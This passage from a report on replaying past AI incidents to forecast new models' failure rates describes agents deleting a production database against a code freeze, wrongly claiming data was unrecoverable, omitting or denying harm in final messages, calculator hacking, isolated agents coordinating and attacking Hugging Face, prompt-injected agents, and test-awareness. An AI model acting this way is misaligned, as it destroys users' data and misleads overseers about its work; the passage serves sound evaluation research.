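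Most rates had changed little between the two models, so the simple assumption that they would stay the same was hard to improve on. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3of the other 9. A developer can't use this result to choose a method before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change. A developer might reasonably start from the previous rate and investigate if the simulation forecasts a large change.

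The simulation can also reveal behaviours that nobody was looking for. An automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. The researchers ran this audit after the fact, and calculator hacking is the only new behaviour of its kind that they know of in the period, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find the next one.

### Where the errors came from

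A forecast can be wrong because users will bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes with their same-system control, the replay of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Here r(5.4 → 5.2) is the forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) is the rate in the control, and r(5.4) is GPT-5.4's real rate. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then

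r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the error from using an older model's conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. If one error is positive and the other is negative, they partly cancel out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how they ran the model, which they say they have since corrected.

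Switching to conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment made less difference than the researchers had expected, which is encouraging for replays between models that share a product. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and serve the same users, so the finding does not show that one company's conversations can predict failures in another company's product.

The result also supports using same-system controls. A developer could have found many faults in the environment before GPT-5.4's release by running GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and comparing the result with that model's known rate. OpenAI has since made these replays part of its release process. Its system card for GPT-5.5 describes how the company estimated rates of disallowed content by having the new model answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations.

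### Simulated tools

ChatGPT conversations need few tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. OpenAI therefore built the tool simulator mentioned earlier, in which a language model writes the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.5 as the candidate, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent.

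The simulator had four sources of information. It had access to the original session, so it could return the original reply to an identical command. It had a copy of the code from that time and could run harmless commands on it. It could also search a database of real tool replies from other sessions and query online services through read-only connections.

To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated endings of the same session and asked which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four sources. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at about the same rates in the simulation as it had in the real sessions.

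A simulated reply can be realistic but wrong, as the identity lookup in the kettle case showed. Such mistakes may average out in a forecast across thousands of sessions, but a single one can reverse the verdict in a replay of one incident. The original session also helps less once the candidate acts very differently from the original system. The researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete code, and an operator that saved less would probably get a less realistic simulation.

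### Do models recognise a replay as a test?

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It classified only about 5% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% rate for real conversations.

The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone might check or grade its work. They found such reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% in traditional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

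However, these replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations, so they do not show what happens when a candidate receives another company's replies. Wang and colleagues found that models can sometimes recognise such replies. A collection of incidents may contain further clues. *DelusionEval* replaced people's names with fictional ones, and its software sometimes added professional titles that look odd in a casual chat.

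A model's behaviour in a test may depend less on recognising the test than on guessing what it measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models as agents in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model that behaves well only when watched would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

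This is a particular concern for incident replays, because the purpose of a test is much easier to infer from a replay that stops just after a user mentions suicide than from a random conversation. An evaluator could mix the incidents with similar conversations in which nothing went wrong, then ask the candidate what each test was for.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators normally cannot use a company's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

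In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They used the replies to estimate how often the models misbehave, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Even with errors this large, the estimates could still separate rare problems from frequent ones, because the real rates ranged from about one in 100,000 to thousands of times that.

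WildChat was less reliable for comparing models. In the trial reported by Williams and colleagues, it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recent private conversations also gave more accurate rates, with an average error of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

The collection is especially poor for testing agents. Six of the behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll tracked are closely tied to tools or longer tasks, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations had only one or two user messages. A replay of WildChat would therefore reveal little about a spiral like Brooks's, which developed over weeks.

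The main attraction of replaying conversations is that anyone can give the same ones to several companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 WildChat conversations and 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial safety tests, and the two sets of results ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

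Two such different methods might agree because both detect a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may instead be measuring common faults, such as overconfidence or following instructions badly, and so provide little evidence about rare, serious ones. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would be a better check. Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other three companies, so nobody knows how well the results predict those companies' real failure rates.

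### Bad situations and ordinary use

A collection of past failures is useful for comparing how models respond in bad situations, but it is a poor guide to how often failures will occur. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies by default and in 0.2% when it reasoned at length. In ChatGPT, the reasoning version reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, or 0.0052%. The *DelusionEval* rates are roughly 230 and 40 times as high. The exact ratios mean little, because the definitions and judges differ and the 0.2% probably represents a single reply. Even so, using the *DelusionEval* rates as a forecast for ordinary users would greatly overestimate how often these failures occur.

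Ordinary conversations have the opposite weakness. At a rate of 5.2 per 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 replies would contain about five that reinforce such beliefs, which is too few to compare two models or find out what triggers the problem. *DelusionEval* supplies hundreds of relevant situations, so it can reveal large differences between models with transcripts from only 18 people.

The two kinds of test measure different parts of the same rate. If P(k) is the share of ordinary replies that occur in situation k, and p(B, k) is the candidate's failure rate in that situation, then its overall failure rate is

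r(B) = Σₖ P(k) × p(B, k)

A collection of failures can help estimate p(B, k), although the chosen conversations are often worse than typical ones. The collection provides no information about P(k). Suppose one reply in 1,000 goes to a user with delusional beliefs, and the candidate endorses those beliefs in 1.2% of such replies. It then endorses delusional beliefs in 1.2 of every 100,000 replies overall. If replies to such users are ten times as common, the rate rises to 12 per 100,000, even though the candidate has not changed.

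Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of ordinary conversations in which people asked for personal advice. The problem occurred most often in relationship advice, where Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations. Anthropic then replayed conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic to test whether newer models would handle them better, and they did.

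## Can an agent incident be rebuilt from a public report?

The chatbot studies all began with stored messages. When an agent destroys somebody's data, the operator may have a log, but outsiders usually have only a news story, a company statement and perhaps some screenshots. A reconstruction from this material can't show what the original system would do in the same situation again, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what input it had. It can still test how today's agents act in the situation as reported, with a matched control to check the reported cause.

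*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a November 2026 paper from Texas A&M University, applies this idea on a large scale. It describes ROGUE-AI, a group of AI agents that find incident reports, turn them into tests and run the tests on other agents. In its main example, the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live product's database.

### The public record of the Replit deletion

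In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app by giving Replit's agent instructions in plain English. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. It says the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the production database while doing development work.

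The cause of the deletion is less certain. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, an article on a German technology site, Lemkin's screenshots show the agent explaining that it ran the database command db:push because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is the agent's own account, and the agent was wrong about other things. It told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but a backup existed and he got the data back. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), nevertheless calls the loss permanent. The ROGUE-AI researchers cite the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which collects five press reports.

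### From a news story to two environments

ROGUE-AI treats a report as a claim with five parts. In an *environment* that contains a *hazard*, an agent with a certain *task* takes an *action* that causes a *harm*. The hazard is whatever the report blames. An AI agent writes down the claim, and another builds an incident version and a matched control:

| Part of the claim | Public record | Incident version | Matched control |
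|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app with Lemkin | Repair a broken search in a demo app | Same |
| Environment | Replit's platform during a code freeze | An offline copy of a project, with a code freeze in the system prompt | Same |
| Hazard | Development and the live product share a database | The project's tests use the production database | The tests use a temporary database |
| Action | By the agent's account, db:push | Run the tests | Same |
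| Harm | Deletion of production data | Loss of 1,206 production records | None |

In the incident version, preview, testing and production share one database, and the tests begin by recreating the table of executives. An agent that repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work therefore wipes the live records. A project file documents the shared database, so the agent can discover the danger by reading it.

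After each session, ordinary code checks whether the records are still there, because the agent's own account can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

However, the rebuild changes the action. Lemkin's agent apparently sent a command to the database after many orders to change nothing. The agent in the rebuild runs tests, which a programmer might do during a freeze without considering it a change. The rebuild is a reasonable test of the shared database, but it can't measure how readily an agent would override a direct order because a database looked empty.

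### The hazard's effect and the five conditions

For a model M, the researchers define the hazard's effect as

τ(M) = P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

The "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard, instead of comparing real cases that may differ in other ways. The report is correct for that model if τ is above zero. Across all the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

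A rebuild has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some course of action causes the harm in the incident version | A reckless script, and a model told to be reckless, both cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No course of action causes the harm in the control | The same reckless runs do no damage there |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
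| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger inducement than in the report | A model from another company walks through the task |
| Fidelity | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A card links each element to a sentence in the report |

If no agent could reach the production database, a harm rate of zero would not show whether agents avoid the harm. If the control also lacked the code freeze, the missing freeze might explain a difference in harm rates. When the hazard is reachable, the harm requires it and nothing else differs, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that rebuild. The other two conditions, natural path and fidelity, determine whether the estimate applies to the reported incident. A rebuild in which the user orders the agent to run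 the tests immediately could satisfy the first three conditions and still test a different event.

The second condition also means that the low harm rates in the controls are largely a result of the design, since a build passes only if even a reckless script can't do the damage there. In the Replit control, an agent may run the tests just as often as in the incident version, but the tests can't touch the live records. The comparison shows that the shared database makes an ordinary test run destructive, but not that it leads the agent to run the tests.

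An evaluator would learn more about the decision from a control that left the harm possible. In the kettle case, the evaluator could keep both customers named J. Marsh but have the customer give the correct order number. The agent could still refund the wrong order, so a drop in wrong refunds would suggest that the ambiguity had caused them.

### How often the harm recurred

ROGUE-AI's agents collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76 reports and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a Swedish television series to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and found that human error was the cause. The researchers excluded some cases, including those in which the agent's own decision had not caused the harm, which left 199 incidents. They built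 108 replications of 96 of these incidents, covering every combination of setting and cause in the collection.

Five models ran three times in each version. These are the shares of sessions that ended in harm:

| Model | All incident versions | All controls | Incidents without an attacker | Incidents with an attacker | Incidents with untrusted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 16% | 7% |
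| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 37% | 28% |

The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, is based on a much looser standard, which counts a replication as reproduced if at least one incident session causes harm. By that standard, the five models reproduced 57 of the 108 (53%). A mistake that agents make 5% of the time would appear at least once in 15 sessions with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%. The difference from the control was statistically significant in 32 replications (30%).

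The researchers then worked on the 51 replications in which none of the five models had caused harm. Older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of them. Another 16 reproduced the harm after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the first build lacked. In total, 96 of the 108 replications (89%) reproduced the harm. The researchers made the same changes to the controls and added nothing that went beyond the report. This limits the bias, but repeated attempts to produce a harm will still find it more often than a single fixed test.

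The 51 failures don't show that current models have stopped making those mistakes either. In 44 of them, even a model told to follow every instruction it received caused no harm, so the agent may never have had a realistic chance to fail.

In the Replit rebuild, the five models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in 60 further sessions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of its three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Sonnet 4.6 inside their makers' coding products, both asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing.

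Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. In the other 39, some models caused harm and others didn't, so an evaluator needs these incidents to compare models.

The researchers also ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. The comparison excludes the other 45 replications, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error. Sonnet 5.5 had also built most of the tests, so its result is harder to compare with the others.

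### Why the agents did it

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of these involved no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a production path in a settings file. Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72. By contrast, 88 of the collection's 89 demonstrations by security researchers involved an attacker.

Public reports may exaggerate this contrast. A company quickly notices that a database is missing, but may never notice that someone has copied one. Another limitation is that AI models sorted the incidents, although a second labelling agreed with the first on whether there was an attacker for 66 of the 72 incidents.

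In the replications, all five models caused more harm without an attacker than when the danger came from untrusted instructions, such as text in an email that the agent obeys. But when replications with malicious tools and other attacks are also counted, only GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused more harm without an attacker than with one.

Rebuilding an incident also produces the complete logs that the original report lacked. The researchers used these logs for frozen-prefix replays, in which they cut 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the context unchanged and five times after each of several small edits. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

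At least one edit revealed a cause in 118 sessions. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step or that the agent had never seen the hazard. An edit revealed a cause in 29 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 34 harmful sessions, but in only 11 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49. In another 22 of those 49, the hazard was visible to DeepSeek, but it went ahead anyway and no edit helped.

A related experiment reran whole sessions from the replications that each model had failed most often. When a note after every tool result named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. With a neutral note, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. These experiments explain the agents' decisions better than the matched controls do, because harm remained possible throughout.

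### Tests that AI agents build

AI agents built and reviewed nearly all of these tests, so the researchers checked how much the result depended on the builder. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their written records without seeing the existing versions, and 10 of its builds passed their tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash then caused harm in 11 of 30 incident sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the originals. It caused no harm in either set of controls.

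The averages match well, but the two versions agreed on whether the harm would occur in only 6 of the 11 incidents, about as many as expected from a coin toss. Some of the disagreement comes from running only three sessions per build. If the true harm rate were one in three, three sessions would miss the harm (2/3)³ = 30% of the time, and two identical builds would disagree in 42% of cases. But many of the replications produced harm almost always or never, and chance should rarely cause disagreement in those cases. A single rebuild is therefore weak evidence about a particular incident, even if the average over a hundred rebuilds is reasonably accurate.

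The reviews erred towards rejection. In a trial with 26 builds, the reviews and automatic checks rejected all 8 builds with a serious fault and 11 of the 18 sound ones. Another AI agent had decided which builds were faulty, so the trial partly relied on the kind of AI judgment it was meant to test.

Some replications in the final set still had faults. In seven of the replications that reproduced, the control differed from the incident version in other ways besides the hazard. In four, the agent's instructions contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the report. The researchers removed the sentence and reran those four, and the harm rate hardly changed, going from 27 of 59 sessions to 27 of 57.

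The low cost makes such repetition practical. A replication cost $3.28 on average, including collecting the report, building the test and running all five models. Running the whole set on one more model costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model's price. These figures cover AI model use but not the researchers' time.

### Rebuilding part of an incident

Some incidents are too large or depend too much on private systems to rebuild completely. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, which an offline test can't recreate, so ROGUE-AI tests only the first step.

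They gave 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents separate workspaces and left half of them without a key they needed for their task. A settings file listed a message board that nobody had told the agents to use. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted. These results support the idea that an available channel is enough to start such coordination, although no agent passed on a key and the agents ran on a different company's model. The results provide no evidence about the attack that followed.

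### Other projects that rerun incidents

Gensee, a company that tried to reproduce part of the later stage of the Hugging Face incident, used a live agent but no matched control. Squidbrake, another project, takes the commands from 12 reported incidents and checks whether its own safety rules would stop them. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, rerun recorded agent failures to test repairs to the surrounding code. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, describe CVE-Genie, which reproduces publicly catalogued software flaws. The projects differ in whether a model makes the decision again and whether there is a control without the suspected cause:

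| Project | Does a model decide again? | Matched control? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle | No, scripted replies replace the model | No | 6 |
| Gensee | Yes | No | 1 |
| Squidbrake | No | No | 12 |
| CVE-Genie | Not applicable, because it tests software | No | 428 |
| ROGUE-AI | Yes | Yes | 96 |

Chronicle instead tests whether a repair to the code works. In one of its six cases, a tool issues a refund whose size comes from the order number, as though the kettle shop had refunded £1,042 for order 1042. The test sends the recorded request to a repaired tool and checks that the tool blocks the payment. All six tests failed with the original code and passed with the repaired code. Comparing the two versions is a sort of control for the repair, but it can't show whether a model would make the bad request again. Chronicle can run any chosen step live, so a developer could use a real model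 for that step, but Chawla and Koul did not test this.

Their method also shows that one incident covers little of a program. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and no test based on the recordings could have detected 110 of them. Many of the 110 were in code that the recorded request never reached.

CVE-Genie's AI agents find the vulnerable version of a program, rebuild the environment it ran in and demonstrate the flaw. They succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Ullah and colleagues contrast this with an earlier project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws by hand. One verified demonstration is enough to show that a software flaw exists, whereas reproducing an agent incident requires repeated runs and a control.

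Both features already exist in AgentDojo, a security benchmark that runs agents on the same tasks with and without planted instructions, but its designers invented the tasks. ROGUE-AI's contribution is to combine live decisions and controls with reported incidents.

### Does this count as replication?

A rebuild does not show what the original agent had received before it acted. ROGUE-AI fills the gaps with neutral defaults and marks them, and it forbids the builder to add pressure or hints. But a generic system prompt may be safer or more dangerous than the one Replit used. Lemkin's agent had also worked with him over many exchanges, while an agent in the rebuild has at most 26 turns.

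The missing context probably explains many of the failed replications. Of the 12 that never produced the harm, seven concerned destructive actions or cloud services, where the reports included the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The researchers accept that a failed replication doesn't prove a report wrong. They suggest filling in the missing context in many plausible ways and running every version, as an engineer can reconstruct a road crash using a range of possible distances.

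The original model may be unknown or no longer available. In the Replit case, heise reports that it was apparently Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers did not run, so the rebuild has no control run on the original system. They reply that a positive result shows the incident can happen today, whichever model was responsible then. That is a good answer for a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its production database, but it doesn't establish why Replit's agent acted as it did.

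The reply is weaker for the 23 incidents that only older or less capable models reproduced. The researchers describe these as mistakes that current models no longer make. But Llama-3.1-8B, which reproduced one of them, a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet, is a small model that may have failed for lack of ability. Its failure shows that the mistake is possible in the rebuilt environment, but the original agent may have made it for a different reason.

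The models might also recognise a famous incident from their training data. When the researchers showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident in 12 of 108 cases, and the incidents were reproduced about as often in those cases as in the rest.

The researchers acknowledge that public reports over-represent the incidents people choose to write about, and that harm rates in a simulation may not reflect a product's risk. They tested ten of the destructive incidents in two real coding products and found harm in 3 of 30 sessions for each, close to the 3 and 4 of 30 in the simulation. But all six harmful sessions in the products came from the same incident, so the similar rates provide little evidence about the other nine.

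If Replit still has the session, it could test the original decision more directly. It could start a frozen-prefix replay just before the db:push command, with the real conversation and the apparently empty database, and measure how often the original model and its successors run the command.

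## What does a difference between two systems prove?

Suppose Replit ran that test and found that the original model often repeated the db:push command, while a successor never did. Replit could draw three conclusions from this, each broader than the last and in need of more evidence:

| Claim about the successor | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It would have avoided this incident | Repeated runs of both systems on this incident, from a point early enough for the successor to go its own way |
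| It is safer in situations like this | The same comparison on many incidents of this kind, drawn from both systems' deployments |
| It is safer overall | Failure rates in a fair sample of ordinary use, including kinds of failure that the original model never had |

Even the first claim requires branching runs, because a frozen-prefix replay ends after one response. The original model's incidents alone can't establish the third claim, however many there are. For example, if the successor emails customer lists to strangers and the original never did, those incidents would not reveal the new failure.

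### Whose failures chose the incidents?

Suppose two systems, A and B, each cause harm half the time, so neither is safer. A causes harm 10% of the time in half of all situations and 90% of the time in the other half, its weak spots. B has the same pattern, but its weak spots are unrelated to A's.

An evaluator now collects situations in which A failed. A's weak spots produce nine failures for every one elsewhere, so they make up 90% of the file. If the evaluator reruns both systems on it, their failure rates are

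A: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

How large the difference looks depends on where the incidents come from and whether the evaluator reruns A:

| Incidents | A fails | B fails | Apparent advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, comparing B with the recording | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| A's, with both systems rerun | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| B's, with both systems rerun | 50% | 82% | −32 points |
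| Equal numbers from each, with both rerun | 66% | 66% | 0 |

The same-system control removes the 18 of the 50 points that came from A's bad luck in the original incidents. The other 32 points are a real difference in these situations, but they exist only because the evaluator chose situations where A had failed. To remove them, the evaluator also needs incidents from B's deployments. *DelusionEval* corrects for luck in the same way by rerunning GPT-4o, but most of the transcripts come from GPT-4o's bad conversations, so selection could explain part of GPT-5.4's remaining lead.

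Even after mixing the two files, the safer system can look worse. Suppose system C fails 50% of the time in every situation, while D fails 90% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest. D is slightly safer, failing 45% of the time on average. On C's incidents, C fails 50% of the time and D 45%. On D's incidents, C still fails 50% of the time, but D fails 90%. In an equal mixture, D therefore appears to fail 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for C. The evaluator can detect this by adding situations chosen without regard to either system's failures, such as a random sample of refund requests in which two customers share a name.

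Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks. Some benchmark designers have a panel of models attempt the candidate questions and keep only those that few of the models solve. Li simulated such panels with stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. A member of an eight-model panel scored about 4.1 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With a panel of 96, the penalty was 0.4 points. A file of one system's incidents is like a panel with one member, the worst case.

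Li then had the panels choose tasks using answers to one prompt format and scored the members on their answers to another. About a third of the penalty remained, even though the scored answers had played no part in the choice. This fits the example, in which fresh runs remove the effect of luck but not the weak spots. Rerunning the same prompts might leave a different share, because Li's comparison also changed the prompt format.

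The penalty can extend to related models. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, leaves out older questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight came from the Llama 2 family, and other members of that family lost about 0.7 points relative to comparable models. On the older questions that remained, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, although a later review of the questions may have contributed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reported that filtering a test with one model never improved the rank of a system built on the same base model. A file of one company's incidents may therefore be unfair to that company's newer models too.

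### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that on one incident, A causes harm in 5 of 15 runs and B in 2 of 15. A's rate is two and a half times B's, but chance could easily produce this result. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this unfavourable to A if the two systems were equally dangerous. With n runs per system and m harmful runs in total, of which A caused a, the one-sided probability is

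P = Σ C(n, x) C(n, m − x) / C(2n, m), summed over x from a to m

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of n. For n = 15, m = 7 and a = 5, P is about 0.20. If the evaluator had run each system only once, with harm from A and none from B, P would be 0.5. If the proportions stayed the same, P would fall to about 0.06 with 30 runs each and 0.02 with 45.

A few runs can show that a failure happens, but not how often. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the ROGUE-AI paper, reports 30 further runs of GPT-5.6-luna on each of 15 rebuilt incidents. In one incident, an agent sent account balances out of a shared workspace in all three original runs, but in 20 of the 30 new ones. In another, an agent edited a wiki without approval in one of the three original runs and in 12 of the 30 new ones.

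An average over many tasks can look steady even when results on individual tasks vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times for each combination of model, scaffolding and temperature. A model's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and a temperature of 0 did not remove the variation. Individual tasks were much less predictable. With one type of scaffolding, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the result of a single run would depend on luck for 37.4% of tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), another model's overall score barely changed over five repeats, although its result on 16 of 32 scenarios changed between pass and fail.

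More runs are less useful if they all repeat the same few incidents. Suppose the 15 runs per system were really five runs on each of three incidents, and A's five harmful runs all came from one of them. Fisher's test treats the runs as independent, but the evaluator has found only one situation in which A does badly. Statisticians measure this clustering with the *intraclass correlation*:

ρ = variance between incidents / (variance between incidents + variance between runs of one incident)

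*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to measure how far a single run reflects real differences between agents instead of noise. For system A in the first example, whose failure rate is either 10% or 90%, the variance between situations is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance between runs is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so ρ = 0.64. If an evaluator makes k runs on each incident and N runs in total, they give as much information about A's average failure rate as

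N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Ten runs on each of 20 incidents are worth about 30 independent runs. Fifty runs on each, or 1,000 in total, are worth only 31. One run on each of 200 incidents would be worth 200.

To support the second claim, an evaluator should therefore spend most of the budget on more incidents. The evaluator should first calculate the difference between the systems on each incident, and can then draw whole incidents at random, with replacement, thousands of times to see how much the average difference varies. If several incidents come from the same person, the evaluator should also resample people, as *DelusionEval* did when it tested the effect of extended reasoning. Many runs on one incident are still the right choice for the first claim, which concerns only that incident.

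### Other reasons a candidate may look safer

A candidate released after an incident became public may have learned about it in training. In the ROGUE-AI tests, recognising an incident did not obviously make harm less likely. The five models caused harm in 7 of the 12 incidents they recognised and in 48 of the other 96. But 12 is a small sample, and a model may have learned from an incident that it can't name.

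Unpublished incidents avoid this problem. If the evaluator has only famous ones, altered copies can help detect the problem. A copy of the kettle case might have two customers named P. Osei and an order for a lamp, with the same ambiguity between their orders. If the candidate refunds the wrong order in 5% of runs on the original and 40% on the copies, it has probably learned the original case without learning to check who the customer is.

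A vendor can cause the same pattern by patching one case. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested fixes that check an agent's tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits. With these checks in place, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (4%). The researchers then changed the form of the dangerous action in some of the incidents, and the models caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). For example, one check blocked pages that a website had listed as off limits to automated visitors. When the researchers put the data on a page missing from the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. The two percentages cover different sets of incidents, so they don't measure exactly how much protection was lost, but the added harm is a reason to test a candidate on variations of an incident that its vendor has already fixed.

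The judge's errors can also create a measured difference. Suppose the source system and the candidate each endorse a delusion in half of their replies, but the candidate words its endorsements more cautiously. If the judge misses 10% of the source system's bad replies and 40% of the candidate's, the measured rates are 45% and 30%. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not show that its error rates differ between the systems. People need to label a sample of each system's replies without knowing which system wrote them, so that the evaluator can compare the judge's errors on the two. For many agent incidents, ordinary code can replace the judge, as it did in the ROGUE-AI tests.

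A candidate can avoid harm by doing nothing. A support agent that refuses every refund will never pay the wrong customer. ROGUE-AI excluded the empty replies from Anthropic's safety filter. Counting them as safe sessions would have lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's harm rate from 12% to about 8%. Excluding them was right for a comparison of models, but a customer comparing products would want to know how often the filter blocks ordinary work.

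Safeguards can also reduce the share of tasks a system completes. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the five models caused harm, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a safeguard. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without it, so the reduction is not inevitable, although these figures also come from different sets of incidents. An evaluator should report both how often each system finished the task safely and how often it caused harm. The harmless case used to check an adapter, with only one J. Marsh, also shows whether the candidate refuses ordinary refunds.

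### Tracing a failure to one step

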